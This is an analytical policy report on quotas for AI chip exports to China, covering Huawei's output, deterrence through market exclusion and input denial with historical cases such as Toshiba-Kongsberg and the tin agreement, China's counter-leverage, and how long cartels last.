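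Huawei has confirmed exporting some AI chips but has not said how many. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company had no large-scale plans abroad because it could not satisfy demand in China. It supplied limited volumes to a few countries with particularly strong demand, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*.

Most of the other reports concern possible sales. In June Huawei was only considering offering Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September Malaysia was considering them for a $494 million government project despite an American warning (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Even if Malaysia spent the whole sum on chips at $8,000 each, it would get about 62,000, or 4% of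 Huawei's reported output. For now, suppliers that limited sales to Southeast Asia or Latin America would face little competition from Huawei. Beijing could change this by telling Huawei to put exports ahead of Chinese customers, and it supports a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad.

### Does withholding chips speed up Chinese rivals?

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American chips out of China would help its domestic chipmakers. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI when Washington approved the H200, made a similar case. They argued that Huawei would have a protected home market if Nvidia left, and could use the revenue to develop better chips to sell worldwide. Nvidia's continued presence would keep Chinese developers writing software for its chips and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also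 said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

Saif Khan and Chris McGuire, another former Biden administration official, disagree. They argue that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever chips the United States sells it, and that a shortage of manufacturing equipment holds Huawei back more than a shortage of customers. If so, American chips would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has also argued that Huawei's total output is falling further behind Nvidia's.

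Chinese purchases support part of each argument. Companies ordered more than 2 million H200s when they thought they could buy them, and The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips, so they had not found a full replacement. But Nvidia lost business quickly. In late 2024 it supplied the vast majority of the AI chips used by Chinese cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware, and by May 2026 Huang was putting its share at zero.

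Nvidia's sales in China did not stay at zero. It made $2.4 billion of licensed sales there in the quarter to October, compared with roughly $3 billion a quarter for Huawei, if Huawei's revenue forecast was right. Huawei gave no data for Xu's claim that Ascend had a larger share than Nvidia, but these figures make it plausible. Nvidia was still a major supplier by revenue until it stopped shipping in November.

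Beijing's import policy is harder to reconcile with Sacks's argument. Nvidia can keep customers away from Huawei only if the Chinese government lets them choose. Beijing has instead rationed imports so that they fill gaps in domestic supply. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Beijing was licensing H200 imports case by case, and that companies had to keep most of their American allowances outside the mainland.

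Selling chips to a country to make it dependent is unlikely to work once its government knows that is the aim. The US may have made China less willing to buy by stating this aim publicly. In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" chip would keep the country dependent on American technology. According to World Journal, senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

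Chinese output fits Khan and McGuire's view better in the short run. Huawei was already selling everything it could make, at rising prices, so withholding another 100,000 H200s in 2026 could not have led it to make many more Ascend chips that year. The capacity Huawei used probably came largely from investments that SMIC and the government made before Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, because factories take so long to build.

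Over several years the answer is less certain, because it depends on how long competition from Nvidia would delay Huawei's growth, which nobody has measured. Suppose Nvidia delivers the 750,000 H200s that Washington licensed, and Huawei's output starts at the equivalent of 800,000 H200s in 2026 and doubles each year, reaching 3.2 million in 2028. A six-month delay would reduce Huawei's output by about 940,000 H200 equivalents in 2028 alone, and China would end up with less computing power than if Nvidia had sold it nothing. A one-month delay would reduce that year's output by about 180,000, and China would have much more computing power with the H200s than without them. Beijing's willingness to refuse American chips while its own companies are short of them suggests that the delay would be short.

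Nvidia has a stronger case on software. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the demand for Huawei's Ascend 950PR to the release. Each model that developers adapt to Huawei's chips makes the next switch easier, so withholding chips could raise leakage permanently even if it adds nothing to Chinese production this year.

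Losing the Chinese market is less of a threat to Nvidia itself. CBS News reports that those $2.4 billion of sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Its data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Nvidia can afford its research without Chinese sales while demand elsewhere is this strong.

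Neither side stresses the reason Xu gave reporters, which was that Huawei could not depend on people who offer to sell a chip one day and refuse the next. Washington's reversals over the H20 had shown the risk. A buyer that expects such reversals has reason to invest in its own chips even while it can buy foreign ones. A quota fixed for several years might therefore encourage Chinese rivals less than a more generous policy that changes every few months, but only if Beijing believed the suppliers would keep to the quota.

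## Exclusion from a large market as a deterrent

The members of a quota agreement can't inspect or fine an outside supplier, but they may be able to threaten to bar it from selling in a large market such as the United States. The strength of this threat depends on how much the supplier sells there. Few second-tier suppliers of AI chips are vulnerable to it, because most are either American companies that need export licences anyway or foreign companies with almost no American sales.

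### When the threat works

Let π be the profit a supplier earns each year in the large market, g the extra profit it would earn each year by breaking or undercutting the quota, and p the chance that the members catch it and exclude it. The threat deters the supplier if

p × π > g

If breaking the quota gains a supplier g = 2 and leads to exclusion with probability p = ½, a supplier that earns 8 a year in the large market expects to lose 4, so it is better off respecting the quota. One that earns 1 a year there expects to lose 0.5, so it breaks the quota. It would do so even if exclusion were certain, because it would lose only 1. Exclusion does not deter a supplier that earns nothing in that market, however high p is.

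The formula assumes that exclusion starts at once and lasts as long as the supplier keeps breaking the quota. With a discount factor of 0.9, a three-year delay reduces the first supplier's expected loss from 4 to 2.9 a year in today's terms, and a seven-year delay reduces it to 1.9, which is too little to deter it. A temporary exclusion is an even weaker deterrent. If the supplier can break the quota for five years before a three-year exclusion begins, it gains 8.2 and expects to lose 6.4.

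The chance p is the chance that the members find out multiplied by the chance that they then carry out the threat. If the chance of being caught is 70% but a supplier thinks the government would go through with exclusion only one time in three, p is about 23% and the supplier earning 8 is not deterred. A supplier has reason to doubt the threat because exclusion also hurts the excluding country's own buyers. They usually depend most on the suppliers that sell the most there, which are also the suppliers with the most to lose from exclusion.

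A supplier could also protect its profits by sending the forbidden orders through a subsidiary with no American business. A penalty on that subsidiary alone would cost the group nothing in the United States.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

From 1982 to 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for milling ship propellers, in breach of CoCom's rules. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The main order was worth about $17 million, and American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines.

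The companies had little reason to expect punishment. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, writes that Kongsberg had been working with French, German, Italian and British toolmakers since the early 1970s to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets. Few NATO members enforced their controls properly. The Toshiba sales came to light only because a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported them to CoCom in 1985.

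The US Senate responded in 1987 by voting to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years. The ban would have put about $3.4 billion of annual exports at risk, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *TOSHIBA* (1988). A Toshiba executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* said the company's American operations "would be wiped out", because they all used components from Japan.

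American customers then lobbied on Toshiba's behalf. Tektronix, an electronics company that sold about a fifth of its output to federal agencies, needed Toshiba's one-megabit memory chip for many of its products. It worked with Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Compaq to win assurances that a ban on government purchases would not cover American products containing Toshiba parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intense Lobbying Cools U.S. Anger at Toshiba*. The Reagan administration also opposed sanctions, arguing that working with allies to improve CoCom would be better, according to the CIA's *THE TOSHIBA CASE*. State Department papers of September 1987 in the CIA's files list milder options, such as auditing Toshiba's internal controls.

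The U.S. Code gives the terms that Congress settled on in 1988:

| Companies | Imports into the United States | US government purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading | Banned for three years | Banned for three years |
| The parents, Toshiba and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Allowed | Banned for three years, with exceptions |

Congress also barred military stores from selling Toshiba products, except microwave ovens assembled in the United States. The import ban began about four years after the last machines were delivered. It ended on 28 December 1991, according to the U.S. Customs Service's *Removal of Toshiba Sanction Regulations* (1996).

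The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions* estimates that government purchases from Toshiba came to about $100 million a year. That is 3% of the sales the Senate had threatened, but three years of these purchases would still be worth almost 18 times the propeller-machine order. If profit margins were similar, a 6% chance of the penalty would have outweighed the Toshiba group's profit on the order. However, Toshiba Machine, which made the sale, did not earn the group's American profits. And no one in 1982 could have taken the penalty into account, because Congress had not yet devised it.

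The affair changed the Japanese government's behaviour afterwards more than the threat of losing American sales had deterred anyone beforehand. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* reports that Japan imposed harsh penalties of its own, several executives of both companies resigned and the police arrested some employees. Nearly three years later, the National Academies found that Japan appeared committed to far more rigorous enforcement than before. The threat to Toshiba's American sales probably contributed, though embarrassment and diplomatic pressure would have pushed Japan in the same direction.

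Congress closed the gap between parents and subsidiaries with a general law covering violations after August 1988. Its sanctions apply to any parent, affiliate, subsidiary or successor of the guilty company, as the U.S. Code sets out. But the law is tied to the controls of CoCom, which no longer exists, so Congress would need to pass a new law to protect a chip quota in the same way.

### Companies that left Iran, and those that stayed

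Secondary sanctions penalize foreign companies for dealing with a third country, even when the deal has no connection to the United States. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and gave foreign companies up to 180 days to end most of their business there.

The French oil company Total explained its position that month with reasoning similar to the deterrence condition. It had spent less than €40 million on a large Iranian gas project, while American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing and the company had over $10 billion invested in American assets. Total had left the project by August. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions, but most large European companies with business in Iran left anyway.

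The condition is harder to apply to PSA, Peugeot's parent company. PSA sold about 445,000 cars in Iran in 2017 and none in the United States, but it still suspended its Iranian joint ventures. It was planning to return to the American market and, like most multinationals, relied on banks that couldn't risk losing access to dollars. For such a company, π has to include future sales and the value of access to the financial system as well as this year's profits.

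Exceptions and smaller buyers limited the effect of the sanctions on Iranian oil. The United States let China, India, Japan and five other economies keep buying some of it until May 2019. Iran's oil exports then fell below 500,000 barrels a day, from roughly 2.5 million before the sanctions, but by 2024 they had recovered to around 1.5 million. About nine-tenths went to China, largely to small private refineries that had few dealings with American companies or banks. Like the supplier that earns nothing in the large market, these refineries had little to lose from exclusion.

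The United States also retreated when exclusion proved expensive. In September 2019 it sanctioned two tanker companies belonging to the Chinese shipping group COSCO, but not COSCO itself, for carrying Iranian oil. The cost of hiring tankers rose sharply worldwide, and four months later the United States lifted the sanctions on the company that operated the tanker fleet.

### Importers as police

Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, importing countries helped enforce the exporters' quotas. Most rich countries joined as importers. Each shipment needed a certificate of origin, and when quotas were in force, customs officers in the importing countries were supposed to turn away coffee that exceeded them. Importing members also limited purchases from producers that had not joined.

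This method excludes the surplus coffee instead of the country that sold it. It lowers g, because an exporter that exceeds its quota cannot sell the surplus in the best markets. But g did not fall to zero, because exporters could sell as much as they liked to countries outside the agreement, such as those of the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s these buyers sometimes paid half the member price or less. If a pound of coffee costs 50 cents to grow and sells for $1.20 inside the agreement and 60 cents outside, every surplus pound still earns a profit of 10 cents. Traders also smuggled some of the cheap coffee back into member countries with false papers.

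American roasters and officials resented that the United States paid more for coffee than the Soviet Union did. The US government had joined the agreement largely because it feared that low coffee prices would spread communism in Latin America, and that fear was fading by the late 1980s. Members failed to agree on new quotas and suspended the old ones in July 1989, and coffee prices roughly halved within months.

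A quota on chip exports to China would be harder to enforce than the coffee agreement. Coffee exporters had to accept lower prices outside the quota, whereas Chinese buyers were offered H200s at higher prices than some customers elsewhere paid. Chinese customs officers would also have no reason to turn away extra chips on the suppliers' behalf, although they have held up H200s for Beijing's own purposes. Importers could help more with a quota on sales to friendly countries, whose governments might agree to refuse uncertified chips in return for a reliable allowance.

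### A ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The ban later extended to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.

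Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the economist Scott Barrett gives its trade restrictions much of the credit. In a 1997 model, he assumed that all countries are identical and that each has one company selling the same product in every national market. Governments first decide whether to join an agreement to reduce pollution, and members may then refuse to trade with non-members. Barrett found that the threat of a trade ban could bring every country in, so members would never have to carry it out. But the threat is credible only if enough countries have joined that members would be better off imposing the ban than ignoring it.

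A simpler example shows why the number of members matters. Ten countries each earn 3 a year from trade with every partner, and joining an agreement costs 12. Members trade only with each other. If six of the others have joined, the next country earns 18 − 12 = 6 by joining and 9 by staying out, so it stays out. If seven have joined, it earns 9 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins, and the remaining two then do the same. An agreement can reach this threshold if its obligations take effect only once enough countries have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled.

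The trade ban was not the only reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Supplying countries that want China's cooperation on chips would probably also have to offer it something.

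Chip suppliers are also far from identical. If the United States stayed out of a chip agreement, a trade ban by all the other suppliers would hardly deter it, because those suppliers need American designs and tools. If the United States joined and a small supplier stayed out, the ban could work well, provided the small supplier needed to trade with the members.

### The climate club

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) examines a milder penalty. Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into fifteen regions and looked for clubs that no region would want to leave or join. He found no large club that was stable without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent sustained a wide club, but at $100 even a 10% tariff could not bring in every region.

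The stricter the club's rules, the more a region saves by ignoring them, just as a supplier profits more from breaking a tighter quota. The penalty therefore has to be larger when the rules are stricter.

A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to absorb part of it, so Nordhaus's tariff is more credible than a complete ban. His model assumes that each region considers only its own economic interest, that the game is played once and that non-members do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. For chips, the assumption of no retaliation is the least realistic of the three, given how China has responded to American export controls.

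His penalty would also suit a chip agreement because the tariff covers all goods. It costs a country money even if its chip companies sell nothing to the members, so the country's government has a reason to restrain those companies.

### Who has something to lose

The deterrence condition needs profits in each market, which companies seldom publish, so sales have to stand in for them:

| Supplier | Sales in the United States | Sales in China | Would American exclusion deter it? |
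|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | About a third of its $25.8 billion revenue in 2024 | About $6.2 billion in 2024, mostly of other chips | Yes, but licences already bind it |
| Intel | About a quarter of its $53.1 billion revenue in 2024 | About 29% of revenue in 2024, mostly of other chips | Yes, but licences already bind it |
| Google (TPUs) | Its main market | None known | Yes, but licences already bind it |
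| Huawei | Practically none | About $12 billion of AI processors expected in 2026 | No |
| Cambricon | None known | Nearly all of its revenue, roughly $1.6 billion in 2025 | No |
| FuriosaAI and Rebellions (South Korea) | Little | None known | Hardly |

AMD, Intel and Google have the most to lose from exclusion, but it would matter for them only if the United States itself broke an agreement. The other members would then have to exclude them.

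Huawei and Cambricon have little access to the American market to lose. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and added Cambricon in 2022. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to foreign parties on the list. The list restricts only what a company can buy, but American regulators have also stopped approving new Huawei telecoms equipment, and no American cloud company could safely install Huawei's AI chips. Huawei would remain shut out even if it fully respected a quota, so the United States cannot threaten it with exclusion. The United States could offer to readmit Huawei as a reward, but Congress would be very unlikely to accept that.

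The South Korean start-ups have few American sales today but may hope for more, so the prospect of losing future business could deter them, as with PSA. The threat would be weaker against a start-up that gave up on the American market and concentrated on Asia. The start-ups are too small to replace much of what Nvidia and AMD might withhold.

The memory maker SK Hynix has far more to lose, since more than 60% of its revenue in 2024 came from American customers. But excluding it would severely damage Nvidia, so the threat would be hard to believe. A complete ban on Toshiba was similarly hard to believe after Tektronix and other customers explained what they bought from it.

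Washington can also threaten Huawei's customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules, with penalties that included fines, prison and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS argued that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. Unlike Huawei, a Malaysian cloud company that also buys from Nvidia has a lot to lose, but the threat is weaker against a Chinese state company that buys only Chinese chips.

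### Cutting off what a supplier needs

Input denial means refusing a supplier the fabrication, memory, tools or software it needs to make chips. It threatens the supplier's profit worldwide, whereas exclusion from a large market threatens only its profit there. If a company earns 1 in the United States and 6 worldwide, and could gain 2 by breaking the quota, a 50% chance of exclusion from the American market (an expected loss of 0.5) would not deter it, but a 50% chance of losing all its business (an expected loss of 3) would. Input denial also stops the company from making the chips it would need to break the quota.

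The South Korean start-ups would be especially vulnerable. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's main AI chip and SK Hynix supplies its memory, while Rebellions uses Samsung. The foundry checks in the November 2026 rule give Washington more control over such designers. According to Holland & Knight, only designers based in Taiwan or in a country in one of two favoured groups can qualify as "authorized". South Korea is in one of those groups, so BIS would have to change the rule before using it against FuriosaAI or Rebellions.

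In April 2018, BIS banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for seven years because ZTE had violated a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts and stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then discussed the case with Xi Jinping, and in July BIS lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and $400 million held as security. The ban forced ZTE to accept new terms, but lifting it after three months also gave other companies reason to think that a similar penalty might end early.

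Huawei has already lost most of what the United States can deny it. It lost access to TSMC in 2020, and its revenue fell by 29% the next year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and clarified the controls on software keys, which unlock programs such as chip-design tools. The main inputs the United States could still threaten to withhold are machines, parts and servicing for the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. The MATCH Act would restrict all three.

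That use of the remaining inputs would reduce Huawei's output but would not deter it. A threat deters only if it is conditional, and the MATCH Act would cut off Chinese factories whether or not Huawei exported chips. To deter Huawei from filling the gap left by a quota, the members would have to keep selling it something valuable and stop only if it broke the limit. Congress has been moving away from such sales. However, Huawei has few chips to export as long as its output falls short of Chinese demand.

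Using separate companies can also weaken input denial. For years the Entity List covered only the companies it named, so an unlisted affiliate could keep buying. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, which Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* calls a marked departure from longstanding policy. BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" after six weeks. The suspension runs until 9 November 2026, and BIS may extend it.

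### Threatening countries instead of companies

The November 2026 rule on remote access contains a threat of this broader kind. In the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department promises to monitor countries "that tolerate evasion" and to consider four consequences. Three would apply to the country: import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export control system. The fourth, Entity List designations and temporary export bans, would apply to the foreign persons involved.

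Import restrictions could cover much more than chips. The United States imported about $52 billion of goods from Malaysia in 2024, far more than any data-centre operator there could earn by renting chips to Chinese companies. A Malaysian minister has to consider all of that trade, even if the operator has no American customers. The rule therefore makes up for the main weakness of market exclusion, provided that the government can control its companies.

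The threat is vague, however, because the department commits only to "consider" these measures, and the summary gives no tariff rate or test of what counts as tolerating evasion. The White House has said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Thailand could reasonably ask whether failing to prevent this would count as tolerating evasion even if it hadn't known about it.

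The Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who calls the rule a major step but says "it is all going to come down to enforcement". He also points out that in the mid-2000s the department's lawyers concluded that it could not require licences for computing power abroad. A company that lost business because of the rule might therefore challenge it in court.

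Foreign governments also know that American officials disagree about tougher restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Lutnick of resisting them, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the order. A few days before his trip to China, President Trump defended Lutnick for trying to avoid damage to relations with the country. The Malaysian or Thai government might take the threat seriously and still doubt that it would last beyond the next summit.

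Getting evidence of a violation is another obstacle. Anews describes an indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that the real ones could go to China unnoticed. An inspector who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong, and a host government relying on that inspector would have missed the smuggling too.

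### When China does the excluding

China can threaten the suppliers that comply. In the example at the start of this section, a supplier earning 8 in the United States expected to lose 4 by breaking the quota and to gain 2. If it also earns 5 a year from other products in China, and there is a 50% chance that Beijing will shut it out for respecting the quota, breaking the quota is worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. That is more than the expected loss of 4, so the American threat is too weak. AMD and Intel are exposed in this way because they sell ordinary processors in China, though as American companies they would still have to obey a US order.

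Beijing has used its market this way before. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, the American memory maker, citing security risks. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls. Micron said the ban put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. Before the ban, Washington had reportedly asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's place, since a ban hurts China less if other suppliers fill the gap.

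China's threat to withhold minerals is stronger than its threat to close its market, because it also affects companies that sell nothing in China. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for motors and precision machinery, including chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025, Beijing announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. The Affiliates Rule, an American measure meant to stop companies from evading input denial, had taken effect ten days earlier. Trump and Xi met three weeks after Beijing's announcement. China suspended its controls and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* records. China had thus used its mineral controls to help get the rule suspended.

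China can also put pressure on American allies. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands could expect similar pressure if it joined a chip quota, and paying ASML alone would not compensate neighbouring countries that make cars.

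China also has laws against obeying foreign sanctions. After the American warning about Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said anyone who helped carry out the policy might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could then face penalties whichever government it obeyed.

China's threats also have drawbacks and limits. Mineral controls give other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, and a ban on foreign chips or tools would hurt Chinese companies that cannot yet replace them. The threat of exclusion, whether from Beijing or Washington, also deters a supplier only while it has sales left to lose. If members set the quota for China at zero, Beijing can no longer threaten their sales of AI chips there, and its remaining leverage is minerals and whatever else they still sell in China.

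## Judging whether an agreement is holding

An agreement can formally remain in force after it has stopped limiting supply. Its members therefore need to be able to recognize failure, and earlier cartels are the best guide to what usually goes wrong.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, brought together studies of cartels going back to the nineteenth century. The average lifetime was about five years, but many cartels collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, later examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The averages vary a good deal from sample to sample:

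| Cartels studied | Number | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | 71 | 8.3 years |
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 years |
| Cases brought by the US Justice Department, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years |

Some of the variation in average lifetimes comes from which cartels researchers count. The average for 1920–1939 drops from 8.3 years to 3.7 if it includes only the 28 cartels that World War II did not cut short. Lifetimes also vary widely within each sample. Of the 81 recent cartels, just under a tenth lasted two years or less, and a third of those that lasted five years also lasted ten.

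These figures measure how long cartels existed, which is easier to establish than whether they raised prices. A British government survey from the 1940s found that members of some cartels had carried out their agreements only partly or not at all.

### What ends them

Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey includes detailed histories of 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors broke up just over a third of these cartels, and disputes over shares and other terms ended about a quarter. Only three ended because members cheated. Studies of broader samples attribute 24% to 59% of break-ups to internal trouble, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

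Cheating therefore seems to destroy fewer cartels than Stigler's theory suggests. One reason may be that members work hard to prevent it. Four-fifths of the 81 recent cartels exchanged figures on sales, output or prices. Some European cartels sent theirs to Fides, a Swiss company that added them up and gave members only the totals.

A third of the 81 cartels had also agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that finished the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with such schemes were significantly less likely to break up, while those that actually punished members were more likely to collapse. Punishment may not be the cause, since cartels already in trouble have more occasion to punish. Zhou's study of 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission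 initially found no clear link between how long a cartel lasted and whether its members exchanged information and made payments based on it. A positive effect appeared only after Zhou corrected for which cartels choose to do this.

Outside competition can end a cartel quickly even if its members cooperate. Chinese producers raised their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel ended the next year. The danger also grows as a cartel ages, because outsiders have more time to expand. Among American export associations, a cartel in its tenth year was 28–48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth.

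Large buyers seem to threaten cartels less than Stigler expected. American export associations that sold to a few large importing countries tended to dissolve sooner. But the citric acid cartel of the 1990s supplied Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and neither company used its bargaining power to break up the cartel. The small number of big Chinese chip buyers is therefore a risk to a quota, but probably not a decisive one.

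Impatience is a clearer danger. Two findings fit the theory that members who care less about future profits are more likely to cheat. The 81 cartels were less stable when they had members close to bankruptcy, although market interest rates had no visible effect on them. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow found that a larger sample of over 500 American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

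### The cartels nobody caught

The older international cartels and the Japanese export cartels in the table were legal, but the Justice Department cases and the 81 recent cartels include only those that the authorities discovered. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, show that this can distort the average duration in either direction. Unstable cartels often collapse before anyone notices them, so a sample of discovered cartels can contain too few of them and overstate how long cartels last. It can also contain too many easily detected cartels, which the authorities catch early, and so understate how long cartels last.

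The two effects partly cancel out, and Harrington and Wei conclude that the overall bias is modest. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both. At that rate the average cartel lasts about six years (1/0.17). About 57% survive three years (0.83³) and 16% survive ten.

This is a poor forecast for a legal agreement, because cartel lifetimes alone do not separate the risk of collapse from the risk of discovery. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of the 81 recent cartels, and a quota ordered by governments would mostly avoid that danger. Most published opinions put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at between 10% and 33%, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, but Harrington and Wei show that the data on lifetimes are consistent with almost any figure.

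Finland offers a better comparison, because cartels were legal there until the early 1990s and could register with the government. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen) studied 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990 and found at least one nationwide cartel in 134 of them. Allowing for cartels missing from the register, it estimates that almost every industry had one by the end of the 1980s, mainly because cartels rarely ended. Members still had to police themselves, since they hardly ever took one another to court.

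The Finnish cartels were still made up of private companies seeking profit. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow left out cartels run by governments, such as OPEC, because governments have different aims and means of enforcement. A government-backed chip quota would face little risk of prosecution and could use customs records that private cartels lack. But an election or a summit could end it suddenly, and none of these averages includes that risk.

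### The collapse of the tin agreement

The International Tin Agreement shows that a government-backed arrangement can fail even when its members have money and legal authority. Private producers and governments had tried to control tin before. Levenstein and Suslow list three earlier cartels, begun in 1929, 1931 and 1935, that each lasted two or three years. The postwar agreement lasted much longer, from 1956 to 1985, through six successive treaties.

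The International Tin Council in London, whose members included both producing and consuming countries, set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin. The manager of its buffer stock bought tin when the price neared the floor and sold it when the price neared the ceiling. If buying was not enough to support the price, the council could also limit members' exports.

A recession in the early 1980s reduced demand and severely strained the system. The council imposed export controls in 1982, and by mid-1983 members had to cut exports by almost 40%. The last treaty had taken effect in July 1982 without the United States, the largest consumer, or Bolivia, a major producer.

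High tin prices helped producers outside the agreement. Brazil, which never joined, increased its output from about 7,000 tonnes in 1980 to roughly 26,000 in 1985. The extra 19,000 tonnes equalled about 12% of what the non-communist world used in a year. Smugglers took more tin from the members' own mines to Singapore, which had no tin mines but exported the metal.

Buyers also used less tin. Drinks companies switched to aluminium cans, and steelmakers put thinner coatings of tin on the remaining steel cans. Consumption outside the communist countries fell from about 185,000 tonnes in 1979 to around 160,000 by the mid-1980s. Price was only part of the reason, since aluminium cans were also lighter and easier to recycle.

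The buffer stock manager kept buying tin to hold the price up. When members' contributions ran out, he borrowed against the stock he held and agreed to buy more at later dates. By October 1985 the council owned about 52,000 tonnes, enough for four months of consumption, and had promised to buy tens of thousands more. On 24 October the manager announced that he could no longer pay. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, last priced at about £8,140 a tonne, and did not resume for more than three years.

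By mid-1986 tin was selling for less than £4,000 a tonne. The council's metal had been worth about £420 million at £8,140 a tonne, but was worth only half that at £4,000. The council owed banks and brokers roughly £900 million. The creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 Britain's highest court held that members were not liable for the council's debts. The governments settled the next year for £182.5 million, about a fifth of what the council owed.

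A chip quota would not have to defend a price, so it would need no buffer stock and could not go bankrupt in this way. Outside production, smuggling and substitution could still weaken it, as they weakened the tin agreement. The council's own purchases were supporting the tin price, so the price was a poor indicator of the coming collapse. The growing stock and Brazil's output were much better indicators.

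### Signs of failure in the chip market

Members of a chip agreement could watch for five signs, each of which can also have an innocent cause:

| Sign | What would suggest failure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap between restricted and open markets | The gap narrows although buyers still want more chips | Weaker demand, or a newer chip that buyers prefer |
| Outsiders' share of new computing capacity | Outsiders produce more than forecasts made before the agreement | Factories planned earlier start production |
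| Chip imports by intermediary countries | Imports exceed what local data centres can use | A construction boom, with chips arriving before the buildings are ready |
| Requests for exemptions | Exempt shipments grow faster than the quota, and members approve nearly all requests | New civilian uses that the negotiators did not foresee |
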